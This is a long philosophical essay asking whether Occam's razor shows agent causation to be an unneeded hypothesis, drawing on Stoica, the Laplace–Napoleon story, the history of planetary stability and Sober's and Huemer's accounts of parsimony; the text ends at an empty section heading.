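# Occam's razor and free will: is agent causation an unnecessary hypothesis?

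## The argument in outline

Much of the philosophy of free will concerns what causes an ordinary choice. Suppose Alice can have coffee or tea, and she takes coffee. Her hand moves because muscles in her arm contract, the muscles contract because nerves fire, and the nerves fire because of earlier activity in her brain. A friend might instead say that her hand moved to the left-hand cup because she wanted coffee and believed that cup held it. Philosophers disagree about whether a detailed enough account along these lines could list everything that caused her to take the coffee, or whether it would still leave out Alice herself as a cause.

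The physical and psychological accounts both describe event causation, in which one event or state brings about another. Everyone in the debate can accept that Alice caused her hand to move, just as the sun causes sunburn. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incompatibilist (Nondeterministic) Theories of Free Will* sets out a common view on which causation by the sun consists wholly in causation by events and states that involve it, such as the arrival of its ultraviolet light on someone's skin. Likewise, Alice's causing her hand to move would consist in her desires, beliefs and intentions causing it to move.

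Agent causation is the causation of an event by a person, where this does not reduce to causation by events or states in the person. If Alice agent-causes her decision, a complete list of the desires, beliefs and nerve impulses that contributed to it still leaves out one cause, Alice herself. The American philosopher Roderick Chisholm, who defended the idea in the 1960s, concluded that each of us, when we act, is a "prime mover unmoved", meaning that we bring events about and nothing makes us do so. He noted that some people would reserve this power for God.

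The general entry on free will in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a reason for wanting such a cause from Derk Pereboom, a philosopher who himself doubts that agent causation exists. Suppose that the events leading up to a decision make it about 50 per cent probable. If only those events are causally relevant, then nothing settles whether the decision will occur. Alice has reasons to choose coffee and reasons to choose tea, and on this view nothing settles which she chooses. Believers in agent causation want Alice herself to settle it.

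### The positions on free will

Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature leave only one possible future. If it is true, the state of the world long before Alice's birth and the laws of nature guaranteed that she would take coffee. Compatibilism is the view that free will can exist even if determinism is true. A compatibilist might point out that Alice did what she wanted, that nobody forced her, and that she would have responded to a good reason for having tea. Libertarianism, which is unrelated to the political doctrine, is the view that people have free will and that determinism would rule it out. Free-will sceptics think that people lack free will. Hard incompatibilism is the sceptical view that free will is incompatible with both determinism and chance.

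Agent causation is mainly a libertarian idea, but not all libertarians accept it. Balaguer (2023), in *Libertarianism*, divides libertarians into three camps. Agent-causal libertarians hold that people agent-cause their free decisions. Event-causal libertarians appeal only to ordinary event causation, which they say must be probabilistic, so that Alice's reasons cause her decision without guaranteeing it. Non-causal libertarians hold that free decisions have no cause at all. A few compatibilists have also adopted agent causation. Franklin, in *If Anyone Should Be an Agent-Causalist, Then Everyone Should Be an Agent-Causalist*, argues that the reasons for believing in it are not exclusive to libertarians.

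Physicalism is the view that everything is physical, or that the way physical things are fixes everything else. It leaves several of these positions open. Many physicalists are compatibilists, and some are sceptics. Balaguer develops a form of libertarianism that is compatible with physicalism, on which human decisions are events in the brain. But a physicalist will find it hard to accept that a person's causing something is more than the causal activity of her neurons, and there is a short argument for leaving out this extra cause.

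### Stoica and the unneeded hypothesis

The physicist Stoica (2024) states that argument compactly in *Freedom in the Many-Worlds Interpretation*, a paper mainly about whether free will could survive if the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics were true. On that interpretation, every outcome that has some chance of happening does happen in some world. He uses the example of Alice and her coffee.

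Before turning to the many worlds, Stoica takes up a difficulty Chisholm had raised against his own view, which is to explain how an agent's causing an event differs from the event's just happening in the agent. Chisholm could not point to a further event inside the agent, since that would turn agent causation back into event causation. He answered that everyone who uses the concept of causation faces a similar problem. Stoica finds this unsatisfying. He imagines an experimenter who could record everything that went on in an agent, down to the smallest scale, and asks how the experimenter could tell whether an undetermined event in the record happened by itself or was caused by the agent as a prime mover.

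The data would be the same with or without agent causation, so they count neither for nor against it. To get any further, the physicalist needs a rule for choosing between hypotheses that fit the data equally well. Stoica names Occam's razor, the principle that one should not posit more than one needs. He writes that the microphysics of agents works well without assuming that they contribute anything more than being subsystems of the world. Alice, for example, is a region of matter that obeys the same equations as the rest, and calculating what that region will do requires no extra term for its being Alice. A physicalist asked about free will can therefore reply that agent causation is a hypothesis he does not need, as Laplace, in the well-known story, told Napoleon about God.

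Stoica aims this argument at both libertarian and compatibilist accounts, but it seems to count more against agent causation than against compatibilism. A compatibilist who thinks that Alice's causing the movement just is certain events in her brain causing it posits no additional cause for the razor to remove. Whether those events deserve the description "Alice chose freely" is a question about how to describe causes that everyone already accepts, and Stoica thinks any such description is an interpretation of the physics. An agent-causalist does posit an additional cause, so the razor applies to that view.

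Stoica also sees a difference between free will and Laplace's God, because we seem to experience free will, whether or not we are physicalists. That experience may reveal something real, or it may be an emergent phenomenon, or an illusion that is useful for motivating people and building societies whose members can rely on one another. He suspects that without it, nobody would have arrived at the idea of free will by studying matter. He thinks hard incompatibilism is the most logical conclusion for a physicalist, who would then have reason to give Laplace's reply to Napoleon about free will, but he does not draw that conclusion himself. He says that, from the point of view of physics, he does not know what free will is or even whether it exists. In the rest of the paper, he argues only that many worlds would leave room for free will, partly by letting present choices help to fix the initial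 conditions of the universe.

### The four premises

Spelled out, the argument runs as follows.

1. We should not posit what we do not need in order to explain anything.
2. Agent causation would be a cause over and above physical causes.
3. Physics accounts for the movements of human bodies without agent causation.
4. Nothing else that we know of needs agent causation.

So we should not posit agent causation.

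Premise 1 is a rule about what to believe, and premise 2 applies it to agent causation by classing agent causation as an addition. Premises 3 and 4 together deny that the addition is needed. Only premise 3 draws on physics. It rests on causal closure, the claim that every physical event has a sufficient physical cause, or a probability fixed by physical causes alone. Even if closure held without exception, the argument would be incomplete, because people also deliberate, feel as if they are choosing, and hold one another responsible. Premise 4 has to cover these facts too, and because it is a negative claim about everything else we know, it is the hardest of the four to establish. Stoica's remark that we seem to experience free will is in effect a doubt about premise 4.

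The conclusion concerns only whether we should posit agent causation. Whether we can also infer that agent causation does not exist depends on how strong a version of Occam's razor we accept.

Each premise has opponents. *Personhood and Freewill* (*The Philosopher*, 2004) attacks the use of premise 1, calling the appeal to the razor against free will an abuse of it and adding that Ockham was a thoroughgoing libertarian. Philosophers such as Timothy O'Connor, Jonathan Jacobs and E. J. Lowe reject premise 2. They hold that all causation is at bottom causation by persisting things, so when Alice causes something, she does only what stones and acids also do. Anyone who agrees with Descartes that a non-physical mind acts on the body through gaps in the physical chain of causes must reject premise 3.

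Philosophers have opposed premise 4 on several grounds. C. A. Campbell and O'Connor have appealed to the experience of deciding as evidence for the kind of freedom that libertarians believe in. Peter van Inwagen has argued that we have good reason to think people are sometimes responsible for what they do, and that responsibility requires free will. List, in *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will*, appeals to the human and social sciences, which he thinks could not explain behaviour without treating people as agents who choose among open alternatives. But List's free will emerges from physical processes and depends on them, and van Inwagen's argument, if it works, shows that people have free will but not how free actions come about. An opponent of premise 4 who wants to defend agent causation in particular therefore needs a further argument.

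### Why the argument does not depend on determinism

The claim that physics leaves no room for free will is usually associated with determinism, and the best-known argument in the field, van Inwagen's Consequence Argument, relies on it. Van Inwagen argues that if determinism is true, our acts are consequences of the laws of nature and events in the remote past. Neither the laws nor what happened before we were born is up to us, so our acts would not be up to us either. To show from this that nobody has free will, a critic must add the premise that determinism is true. Physics does not currently establish that premise, because quantum mechanics has both deterministic and indeterministic interpretations, with no consensus between them.

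None of the four premises refers to determinism. Suppose Alice's choice depends on a quantum event in her brain that gives coffee and tea an equal chance. Determinism is then false, and the Consequence Argument does not apply to her. But physical causes still fix the chances, which is all premise 3 requires.

An agent-causalist may protest that this case leaves unexplained why Alice took coffee and not tea, and that her own causal contribution explains it. The luck objection, which van Inwagen and Alfred Mele have pressed against agent-causal theories, makes this doubtful. If Alice agent-causes a decision for coffee, and until then could have agent-caused a decision for tea, then nothing about the world up to that moment explains why she caused one and not the other, so her causal contribution is itself left unexplained. The agent-causalist can reply that the difference is no accident, since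 it lies in how Alice exercised her free will. That may be a fair description of what free will would be if people had it, but it gives someone who doubts that they have it no new reason to believe in agent causation.

The two arguments also differ in a deterministic world. *No Easy Compatibilism* describes Ned Markosian as defending compatibilism by appealing to the fundamental role of agents as causes.

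On Markosian's view, a person could agent-cause an action that the past and the laws of nature had already guaranteed. An argument from determinism therefore does not count against this view, but the argument from parsimony applies unchanged. If physical causes were enough to guarantee that Alice's hand would move towards the coffee, it is hard to see what her agent-causing the movement would help to explain.

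Balaguer's list of arguments against libertarianism includes the argument from determinism, the luck argument, and a closer relative of the argument from parsimony, the argument from naturalism: libertarian freedom is incompatible with a materialistic view of the world, materialism is true, and so people do not have that freedom. He remarks that this argument almost never appears in the literature, although he thinks a lot of people have it in their heads. The argument from parsimony requires less, since its defender need not show that agent causation contradicts physicalism, or even that physicalism is true. Someone who believed that consciousness was non-physical but had no effect on the body could accept all four of its premises.

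Most philosophers could accept the conclusion without changing their minds about free will. In the latest PhilPapers survey, from 2020, 1,758 philosophers answered the question about free will. PhilPapers' *Free will* reports that 59.2 per cent accepted or leaned towards compatibilism, 18.8 per cent libertarianism and 11.2 per cent the view that there is no free will, while 4.6 per cent were agnostic or undecided. Opinion had changed little since the previous survey, in 2009. In a comparable group of departments, compatibilism rose from 59.1 to 62.8 per cent, libertarianism fell from 13.8 to 12.8, and the denial of free will fell from 12.2 to 10.0. The question did not mention agent causation, but libertarians disagree about it and only a few compatibilists accept it, so probably well under a fifth of philosophers believe in it.

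## What Laplace told Napoleon, and what he thought about the will

A physicalist who calls agent causation an unneeded hypothesis borrows a line from a story about Pierre-Simon Laplace (1749–1827), the French mathematician and astronomer. In the familiar version, Laplace presents Napoleon with a large book on the system of the universe. Napoleon has heard that the book never mentions God and asks why. Laplace answers, "I had no need of that hypothesis." The evidence better fits a narrower remark than this one, which sounds like a dismissal of God on the grounds that physics can do without him. The narrower remark is also a better guide to when this kind of argument works.

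### The evidence for the remark

Only one eyewitness account of Laplace and Napoleon discussing God survives. The British astronomer William Herschel met both men in France and described their conversation in his diary for 8 August 1802. Napoleon, then First Consul, exclaimed at the extent of the heavens and asked who had made it all. Laplace wanted to show that a chain of natural causes could explain how the system had formed and why it lasted, and Napoleon disagreed. Herschel recorded no remark about a hypothesis.

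The remark was in print by 1825, in a book by Francesco Antommarchi, who had been Napoleon's doctor on Saint Helena. Antommarchi has Napoleon recall congratulating a man he calls only "L" on a new work, and asking why it never mentioned God, whom the mathematician Joseph-Louis Lagrange mentioned constantly. L replied that he had not needed that hypothesis. L cannot be Lagrange, since Napoleon is comparing the two, so Laplace is the obvious candidate. But Antommarchi was reporting Napoleon's memory of a conversation many years earlier.

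The usual version of the story comes from W. W. Rouse Ball, an English historian of mathematics writing in the late nineteenth century, who called it well authenticated. In his account, Laplace drew himself up and answered bluntly. Napoleon, much amused, repeated the answer to Lagrange, who said that it was a fine hypothesis and explained many things.

The French astronomer Hervé Faye argued in 1884 that the story had changed as it spread. He thought Laplace had told Napoleon that Newton was wrong to call on God to repair the planetary system from time to time, and that Laplace had no need of such a supposition. On this account, the hypothesis Laplace didn't need was God's intervention in the planetary system, not God's existence.

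Faye was writing some eighty years after the event and offered this only as what he believed had happened. His one piece of testimony came from Laplace's younger colleague François Arago. Shortly before his death, Laplace learned that a biographical collection was about to print the anecdote, and he asked Arago to have the publisher remove it. This suggests that Laplace had said something of the kind and disliked how people understood it, but his actual words remain uncertain.

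Laplace's published criticism of Newton makes Faye's account plausible. In his *Exposition of the System of the World*, Laplace quotes Newton on the need for God to repair the solar system and objects that the planets' mutual attraction cannot upset it as Newton supposed. He does not deny a supreme intelligence, and suggests that it might have made the arrangement of the planets depend on a more general phenomenon. His private beliefs are harder to establish. Napoleon said that Laplace had admitted to being an atheist, but in 1809 Laplace wrote to his son that he prayed for God to watch over him.

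### Newton's repair and Laplace's calculation

If the Sun had only one planet, Newton's law of gravitation would keep it on the same ellipse for ever. But planets also attract one another. These pulls are weak, since even Jupiter has only about a thousandth of the Sun's mass, but their effects might accumulate over long periods. Newton wrote at the end of his *Opticks* that the resulting irregularities would be "apt to increase, till this System wants a Reformation". Wright explains in *The Final Piece in the Solar System-Stability Puzzle?* that Newton thought God would then step in and restore order. Leibniz, who believed in God as firmly as Newton did, complained to the Princess of Wales that Newton must have a poor view of God's power if he thought God had made a clock that needed mending.

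The most troubling irregularity was in the motions of Jupiter and Saturn. When astronomers compared ancient observations with modern ones, Jupiter seemed to be speeding up and Saturn slowing down. Edmond Halley included both changes in his astronomical tables as permanent trends. If the trends were real, Jupiter was slowly moving towards the Sun and Saturn away from it.

*Is the Solar System stable?* (Laskar, 2012) describes how long it took to explain this. Leonhard Euler calculated that both planets' speeds were changing in the same direction, contrary to observation. Lagrange got the directions right in 1766, but his calculation was faulty. In 1773 Laplace found that, to the accuracy of his calculation, the planets' mutual attraction produced no lasting change in their average speeds. To explain the observations, he suggested that comets, whose masses nobody then knew, might have passed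 close enough to disturb the two planets.

Laplace solved the problem about a decade later. If Jupiter and Saturn affect only each other, conservation of energy requires one to slow down as the other speeds up, in a ratio that depends on their masses and their distances from the Sun. Laplace calculated that Saturn's slowing should be 2.32 times Jupiter's speeding up, and Halley's figures gave 2.42. This was close enough to convince him that the planets were responsible, so he looked for a disturbance that repeated slowly enough for astronomers to mistake it for a permanent trend.

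Jupiter circles the Sun five times in almost exactly the time Saturn takes to circle it twice, about 59 years. The planets therefore keep passing each other at nearly the same places in their orbits, and small pulls that would otherwise cancel out build up. Because the match is not perfect, these places gradually shift and the pulls eventually reverse. In the figures Laplace used, twice Jupiter's average yearly motion is 60.657 degrees and five times Saturn's is 61.065. The difference of 0.408 degrees a year adds up to a full circle in about 880 years, the period of the disturbance.

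The pull responsible is very weak, because it depends on the cubes of small numbers that measure how far the two orbits depart from circles. But it keeps the same direction for centuries, so it moves a planet much further than an equally strong pull that soon reverses. The displacement grows with the square of the period, so a pull with a 900-year cycle has about two thousand times the effect of an equally strong one with a 20-year cycle.

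Laplace, in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (English translation, 1902), recalls the "long and tedious calculation" that confirmed this. It showed that the disturbance moves Jupiter up to about 0.3 degrees from where it would otherwise be, and Saturn up to about 0.8 degrees in the opposite direction. It also explained why Johann Lambert, who compared modern observations only with one another, had found changes opposite to Halley's. A disturbance that reverses every few centuries would produce that result. Laplace's theory matched observations made between 1582 and 1786 to within 2 arcminutes (sixtieths of a degree), whereas Halley's tables were off by more than 20. It also matched Babylonian observations from 240 and 228 BC to within one arcminute.

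This calculation most directly replaced Laplace's own hypothesis about comets. It also counted against divine repair, because it removed the best evidence that the irregularities were growing.

### Did Newton think of the repair as a scientific hypothesis?

Badino's *Heavenly Order* rejects the usual story that Newton's theory raised the question of whether the solar system is stable and Laplace answered it. Badino argues that Newton saw stability as a theological matter, and that as scientists, he and his followers worked on particular irregularities, such as those of the Moon and of Jupiter and Saturn. It was "Lagrange, not Laplace" who first posed the general problem, in 1781, and solved it by the standards of the time. Laplace's later books and the influence of his school made the familiar story standard.

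Other historians see more continuity. Suzuki (1996), in *A history of the stability problem in celestial mechanics*, holds that Newton's system did raise the question of stability, at first as a worry that a thin medium between the planets would slow them down. But William Whewell noted in 1833 that Newton did not try to demonstrate either stability or instability. And Badino, in *Stability and Scientific Realism*, points out that Newton, Leibniz and Euler neither defined gravitational stability nor said what would count as a solution.

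If Badino is right, Newton never offered divine repair as a rival explanation of any measurement. An agent-causalist could say something similar about agent causation. People came to believe in it because they think it makes sense of responsibility, or of what deciding is like, not because they were trying to predict how arms move. A complete physical account of arm movements wouldn't affect those reasons, so the physicalist would still have to defend premise 4, that nothing else we know of needs agent causation.

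### The planets are not stable after all

Lagrange and Laplace's proof that the planetary system is stable held only to a first approximation. In 1840 and 1841 Urbain Le Verrier showed that the terms they had left out make a significant difference over long periods. Henri Poincaré later showed that the series astronomers used to calculate planetary motions do not, in general, stay accurate for ever. Computer simulations have since shown that the inner planets move chaotically, so tiny differences in their present positions lead to very different futures. According to *Reduced solar quadrupole moment compensates for lack of asteroids*, a 2025 paper on long-term simulations, moving Mercury's starting point by a few centimetres can determine whether the system stays stable for five billion years or loses Mercury.

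Predictions about the distant future must therefore be statistical. *Mean-element Parareal* (2026) puts the probability of a planetary collision in the next five billion years at about 1 per cent. In *The Influence of Passing Field Stars on the Solar System's Dynamical Future*, Kaib and Raymond (2025) found that passing stars raise the odds of Mercury's orbit becoming unstable by about 50 to 80 per cent, and put the chance that Earth will collide with another planet or leave the solar system at about 0.2 per cent.

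So Newton was right that irregularities could grow until they wrecked the solar system, and Laplace was too confident that they could not. Astronomers have not gone back to divine repair, however, because the possible collisions follow from the same physical laws as the regular orbits, and the system would need repair only if something guaranteed that it would last.

Laplace himself accepted in the *Exposition* that the resistance of light, and the mass the Sun loses by shining, must eventually destroy the arrangement of the planets. He asked whether anyone could still claim that the author of nature meant to preserve it, when fossils showed that so many species had died out. Modern astronomers also expect the Sun to lose mass, mostly as it dies. *Terminal instability of the Solar System triggered by stochastic solar mass loss* (Batygin, Fuller and Adams, 2026) simulates what would happen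 to the outer planets if the Sun shed this mass in separate clumps. In the main scenario, about 40 per cent of the simulated systems broke up or scattered violently before the Sun became a white dwarf, and about 90 per cent destroyed themselves within three billion years.

The explanation of Jupiter and Saturn's apparent trends still holds despite all this. The more general claim that the planets would keep their arrangement indefinitely failed, and it went beyond what Laplace and Lagrange had calculated.

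### Is there a comparable calculation for choice?

On Faye's account, Laplace filled a specific gap with a calculation and drew a conclusion about that gap alone. To argue the same way against agent causation, a physicalist would start from the state of Alice's brain before she chose coffee, apply the laws of physics, and work out which cup she would take, or how likely she was to take each. He would then check the result against what people in that state do.

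Neuroscientists have not produced such a calculation, and Stoica's experimenter, who records everything, is imaginary. Nor has anyone found a discrepancy like the one between Jupiter's predicted and observed positions, because nobody can predict from physics how Alice's hand should move. Agent-causalists therefore have no unexplained movement to attribute to Alice herself, but physicalists also lack a calculation showing that physics explains all her movements.

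The physicalist has to rely instead on general evidence that physical causes are enough. Laplace was in a similar position when he tried to explain why the planets all go round the Sun in the same direction. Newton thought that only an intelligent being could have arranged this. Laplace counted forty-three rotations and revolutions in the solar system that shared a direction, concluded that they must have a common cause, and conjectured that the planets had formed from a cloud of diffuse matter. He could not work out the details, but astronomers now accept a version of his conjecture. A physicalist can reasonably expect a physical explanation of choice too, but he should admit that he does not yet have one and is relying on the past success of physics.

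The lack of a calculation is not evidence for agent causation either. Nobody concludes that something other than physical causes will determine Mercury's position in a billion years just because we can't calculate it.

### What Laplace thought about the will

Laplace's argument about free will rests on the principle of sufficient reason, not on the claim that free will is an unneeded hypothesis. Near the beginning of the *Philosophical Essay*, he states the principle as the rule that nothing can occur without a cause that produces it, and he applies it even to choices between things we are indifferent about. He writes that the freest will cannot make such a choice without a motive that determines it.

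His argument compares two situations that are exactly alike. If the will acted in one and not in the other, nothing would explain the difference, and its choice would be "an effect without a cause". Laplace thinks this is impossible. He calls the opposite opinion "an illusion of the mind", which arises because, when we choose in matters we are indifferent about, we lose sight of our elusive reasons and suppose that we had none.

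Laplace concludes that we should regard the present state of the universe as the effect of its previous state and the cause of the next. He then imagines an intelligence that knows all the forces in nature and the position of everything at one instant, and that is vast enough to analyse this information. Nothing would be uncertain to it, and it would see the future as clearly as the past. Later writers named it Laplace's demon. Laplace thinks the success of astronomy gives a faint idea of what such an intelligence could do. He holds that a molecule of air follows a path as fixed as a planet's, and that we find it harder to predict only because we know less about it.

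An agent-causalist can accept that everything has a cause and still reject Laplace's conclusion. If Alice takes coffee in one situation and tea in another exactly like it, each choice has a cause, namely Alice. To rule this out, Laplace needs the stronger principle that the same causes always produce the same effect. He could raise the luck objection, that citing Alice as the cause does not explain why she chose differently. But the lack of an explanation rules out the two choices only if everything must have an explanation.

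Unlike Laplace's argument, the argument from parsimony does not depend on everything having an explanation. It is compatible with the possibility that Alice might agent-cause her choices, and concerns whether we have any reason to think that she does. Its strength therefore depends on what science and other inquiries can explain without supposing that she does, whereas Laplace's argument would be just as good if nobody knew anything about brains. But only the argument from parsimony counts against Markosian's compatibilist form of agent causation, because an action that earlier events guaranteed satisfies Laplace's principle.

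The difference between the two arguments matters because of quantum mechanics. If two radioactive atoms are in exactly the same state, one may decay within the next hour while the other does not. If an indeterministic interpretation of quantum mechanics is correct, nothing about the atoms or their surroundings explains the difference. Laplace's principle is then false of atoms, and he cannot assume that it is true of people. If a deterministic interpretation is correct, his principle may still be true, but he would need physics to support what he presented as evident.

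The argument from parsimony works on either interpretation. Physicists who think the decay is undetermined do not add that the atom itself settles when it will decay, because this would not change the probability of decay or help to explain any observation. If Alice's choice depended on a similar event in her brain, the physicalist could say the same about the claim that she settled it.

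## What Occam's razor allows one to conclude

Occam's razor comes in two versions, one for concluding that there is no reason to accept an unnecessary hypothesis and one for concluding that the hypothesis is false. A physicist who leaves out the claim that an atom settles when it will decay might mean either, and so might a physicalist who leaves out agent causation.

The philosopher Elliott Sober calls these versions the razor of silence and the razor of denial (quoted in Velasco 2018, a review of Sober's *Ockham's Razors*). Both apply when our evidence favours neither a thing's existence nor its non-existence. Someone who follows the razor of silence then suspends judgement, like an agnostic, whereas someone who follows the razor of denial concludes that the thing does not exist, like an atheist. Taken literally, the remark attributed to Laplace expresses only the razor of silence, but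 Velasco points out that atheists who tell the story usually want the razor of denial.

Scientists and philosophers have used the razor both to stay silent about unnecessary hypotheses and to deny them. Sober's 2026 entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives John Stuart Mill as an example of the first use. Mill saw no point in explaining an event by A and B together when A was enough, which leaves open whether B is true. The psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan went further, arguing that we should deny that an animal had used a higher mental faculty if a lower one was enough to explain what it did.

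### What probability theory supports

Let B be the hypothesis that events in Alice's brain caused her to take the coffee, and G the hypothesis that she agent-caused it. The two are compatible, since she might have been a cause in addition to the events in her brain. Writing Pr for probability, we have

Pr(B and G) ≤ Pr(B)

because B is true in every situation in which B and G are both true. Sober (2015), in *The probabilistic turn*, bases the razor of silence on this inequality. Someone who asserts B and keeps quiet about G cannot run a greater risk of error than someone who asserts both, and will usually run a smaller one. This is so whatever nature is like.

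Denial requires a different comparison, between "B and G" and "B and not G". These are rivals, and their probabilities add up to Pr(B). "B and not G" is the more probable of the two exactly when

Pr(G | B) < 1/2

where the bar means "given". Suppose that B has a probability of 0.8. If the probability of G given B is 0.1, then "B and G" has a probability of 0.08 and "B and not G" has 0.72, so denial is a good bet. If the probability of G given B is 0.6, the figures are 0.48 and 0.32, and anyone who denies agent causation is more likely to be wrong than right. Silence is still safe, because B on its own keeps its 0.8. Probability theory does not say which figure for G is correct, so a physicalist who wants to deny agent causation has to argue for a low one.

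Velasco thinks that even suspending judgement about G needs more support than Sober gives it. B is not a rival to "B and G", since anyone who believes B and G believes B. And suspending judgement always reduces the risk of error, so if that were reason enough, we should believe almost nothing. Velasco believes there is an ant within 100 feet of his front door because he knows how common ants are, although nothing he can observe from his office bears on whether one is there now.

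He is right that the inequality does not settle what to believe. A physicalist can meet the objection by adding that we have no reason to believe in agent causation, not even background knowledge of the kind that supports the belief in the ant. But that is close to premise 4, that nothing else we know of needs agent causation, so the case for silence is only as strong as that premise.

Velasco also thinks denial is sometimes justified. He invents creatures called "can't see ums", which are afraid of people and extremely good at hiding. We wouldn't expect to find evidence of them even if they existed, yet it would be odd to be agnostic about them. Scientists treated phlogiston and the ether in the same way. Nobody argues that we should keep an open mind about phlogiston even though we don't need it. People who want to defend a supposedly superfluous entity instead try to show that it explains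 something after all.

This seems a fair description of how scientists behave, but it is hard to use as evidence that the razor of denial is reliable. Some of the discarded entities had led to false predictions, so scientists did not need the razor to reject them. The others were merely unnecessary. To count their removal as a success, we would have to know that they do not exist, and our only reason to think so is the razor of denial itself.

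### What to count

Parsimony can mean positing few things or few kinds of thing. David Lewis held that only the number of kinds matters. Most philosophers who have written on the subject agree that the number of kinds matters, but some, such as Daniel Nolan, think the number of things does too. Huemer (2009), in *When Is Parsimony a Virtue?*, gives an example that supports them. Le Verrier explained irregularities in the orbit of Uranus by positing one new planet, Neptune. Positing 83 new planets would have added no more kinds of thing, but it would have made his theory worse.

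Agent causation adds a new kind of causation but no new people, since both sides already accept that Alice exists. On Lewis's view, the theory is equally parsimonious whether one person has this power or eight billion do.

Jonathan Schaffer has proposed counting only fundamental entities. Baron and Tallant (2018), in *Do not revise Ockham's razor without necessity*, quote his version of the rule: "Do not multiply fundamental entities without necessity". If someone already believes in atoms and their arrangements, also believing in molecules would then not count against their theory, since molecules derive from atoms. Fiddaman and Rodriguez-Pereyra, in *The Razor and the Laser*, see insight in the distinction between what a theory commits us to and what counts against it, but they reject Schaffer's arguments for replacing the usual razor. Baron and Tallant also oppose the change.

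Schaffer's rule would help List, who holds that free will emerges from physical processes and depends on them. It would help agent causation less, because if Alice causes her decision in a way that doesn't reduce to the causal activity of her neurons, her causing it looks like a fundamental addition. An agent-causalist could reply that Alice's power derives from her brain without reducing to what her neurons do, but would then have to explain what "derives" means.

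### Why a simpler theory might be more probable

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes parsimony from elegance, which concerns how simple a theory's principles are. Both make a theory convenient, but that is no reason to think it true. Belot, in *Sober as a Judge*, calls it "a ferociously difficult problem" to explain why simplicity should be evidence about the world. In an unpublished manuscript, Newton justified his rules of parsimony by saying that God had created the laws of nature. A physicalist who wants to use the razor as Laplace is supposed to have used it can hardly use this justification.

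Huemer examines four modern answers. The most straightforward appeals to the track record of science. Scientists prefer simple theories, and they have been very successful at finding true ones. If simplicity were not a sign of truth, they would probably have done worse. But the argument is circular if we rely on simplicity to recognise their success, for example by thinking a theory is true because its truth is the simplest explanation of its accurate predictions. It also doesn't explain why simplicity works, so it gives little guidance about whether simplicity will work outside science.

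Another answer starts from the fact that there is a simplest possible theory of any phenomenon but no most complex one. Suppose we can rank complexity as 1, 2, 3 and so on without end. The probabilities that the true theory has each degree of complexity must add up to 1:

Pr(C₁) + Pr(C₂) + Pr(C₃) + ... = 1

An endless series of equal probabilities cannot add up to 1, but 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on can. The statistician Harold Jeffreys proposed assigning probabilities to scientific laws in this way. A sum of 1 only requires that the probabilities eventually approach zero, so degree 3 could still be more probable than degree 1. Huemer replies that it is more natural to suppose that they fall steadily, since otherwise we would wonder what was special about degree 3.

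Karl Popper objected that simpler laws are often special cases of more complex ones. Fleig-Goldstein, in seminar notes on *Ockham's Razors*, gives the example of the straight line y = a + bx, which is the parabola y = a + bx + cx² with c equal to 0. If the second equation covers every line as well as every parabola, the line cannot be more probable. A defender of Jeffreys can make the two equations rivals by stipulating that c is not 0 in the parabola. But then calling the line more probable means claiming that c is more likely to be exactly 0 than not, which Sober finds implausible.

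Even if Jeffreys was right about equations, his argument works only if there is an endless series of theories, each more complex than the last. Hypotheses about planets form such a series, since Le Verrier could have posited two planets, three or any larger number. But the question of whether people agent-cause their decisions has only two answers, and it is hard to see what a third or fourth theory would be.

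In his next answer, Huemer allows that the world is as likely to be complex as simple. Suppose that there are two simple theories and ten complex ones. If the theories in each group are equally probable, each simple theory has a probability of 1/4 and each complex one has 1/20. Complex theories could often outnumber simple ones, because each new entity can have many different properties, and each possibility gives us another theory. But the result depends on how we group theories. "Alice agent-causes her decisions" might be one theory or hundreds, one for each account of when her power operates and how strong it is. If we count it as hundreds, each detailed version is improbable, but the general claim that one of them is true need not be.

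In *The Perils of Parsimony*, Roche (2018) argues against the view that, other things being equal, the more parsimonious of two theories is more probable. If Roche is right, Occam's razor cannot show which theory is more probable without further evidence.

### Simpler theories and riskier predictions

The answer Huemer finds most promising concerns likelihood. In ordinary English, "likelihood" means probability, but in statistics the likelihood of a hypothesis is how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. Sober explains the difference with the example of a noise in the attic. If gremlins were bowling up there, you would very probably hear a noise, so the gremlin hypothesis has a high likelihood even though it is very improbable.

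A simple theory tends to allow fewer possible observations than a complex one. Suppose a simple theory allows two equally probable results, while a complex theory allows those two and two more, all equally probable. If one of the shared results occurs, its probability was 1/2 under the simple theory and 1/4 under the complex one, so the evidence favours the simple theory by 2 to 1. Adding entities usually lets a theory fit more observations. Le Verrier could adjust the mass and orbit of one planet, but with 83 planets he would have had 166 things to adjust and could have fitted almost any data.

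Huemer tests this explanation with a case in which the simpler hypothesis is the worse explanation. If your lamp and your computer go off at the same moment, a power failure is a better explanation than a burnt-out bulb and an unrelated crash. But suppose you leave both running, go away for six months, and find them both off when you return. Now the bulb and the crash are the better explanation, since both could easily happen in six months, whereas a power failure would have to be in progress just as you came home. The power failure is still the simpler hypothesis, but its simplicity no longer seems to count in its favor, which is what we should expect if likelihood is what makes simplicity valuable.

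Sober also bases one of his two justifications of parsimony on likelihood, and applies it mainly to common causes. In an example from *Ockham's Razors*, Susan sees a red sailboat on a lake every day for a week. If one boat in ten is red and she saw the same boat every day, the probability of seven red sightings is 1/10. If she saw a different boat each day, the probability is (1/10)⁷, or one in ten million.

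The reasoning depends on assumptions that the following case makes explicit. Two actors in a play fall ill, and they may have eaten the same meal. Let p be the probability that a meal is bad. If it is bad, the actors fall ill with probabilities x and y, and if it is fine, with probabilities a and b. If they shared a meal, the probability that both fall ill is

xyp + ab(1 − p)

If they ate separate meals, it is

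[xp + a(1 − p)] × [yp + b(1 − p)]

Subtracting the second expression from the first leaves p(1 − p)(x − a)(y − b), which is positive whenever bad food makes each actor more likely to fall ill. If a tenth of meals are bad, and a bad meal raises each actor's chance of illness from 10 to 90 per cent, both will fall ill 9 per cent of the time if they share a meal and about 3 per cent if they eat separate meals.

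The calculation assumes that, once we know whether the food was bad, one actor's illness is no further evidence about the other's. It also assumes that separate meals go bad independently and that the probabilities are the same on both hypotheses. If the same food made one actor ill but protected the other, (x − a)(y − b) would be negative, and the two illnesses together would be evidence of separate meals. Sober concludes that we should prefer common causes only where such assumptions are true.

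Sober warns in his encyclopedia entry that evidence for a common cause is not yet evidence about what sort of cause it is. Suppose Alice reaches for the coffee and says "Coffee, please". It would be strange if the two actions had unrelated causes, and an agent-causalist might try to argue from this that Alice herself is their common cause. But a decision in her brain would also be a common cause of both.

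### Do simpler models predict better?

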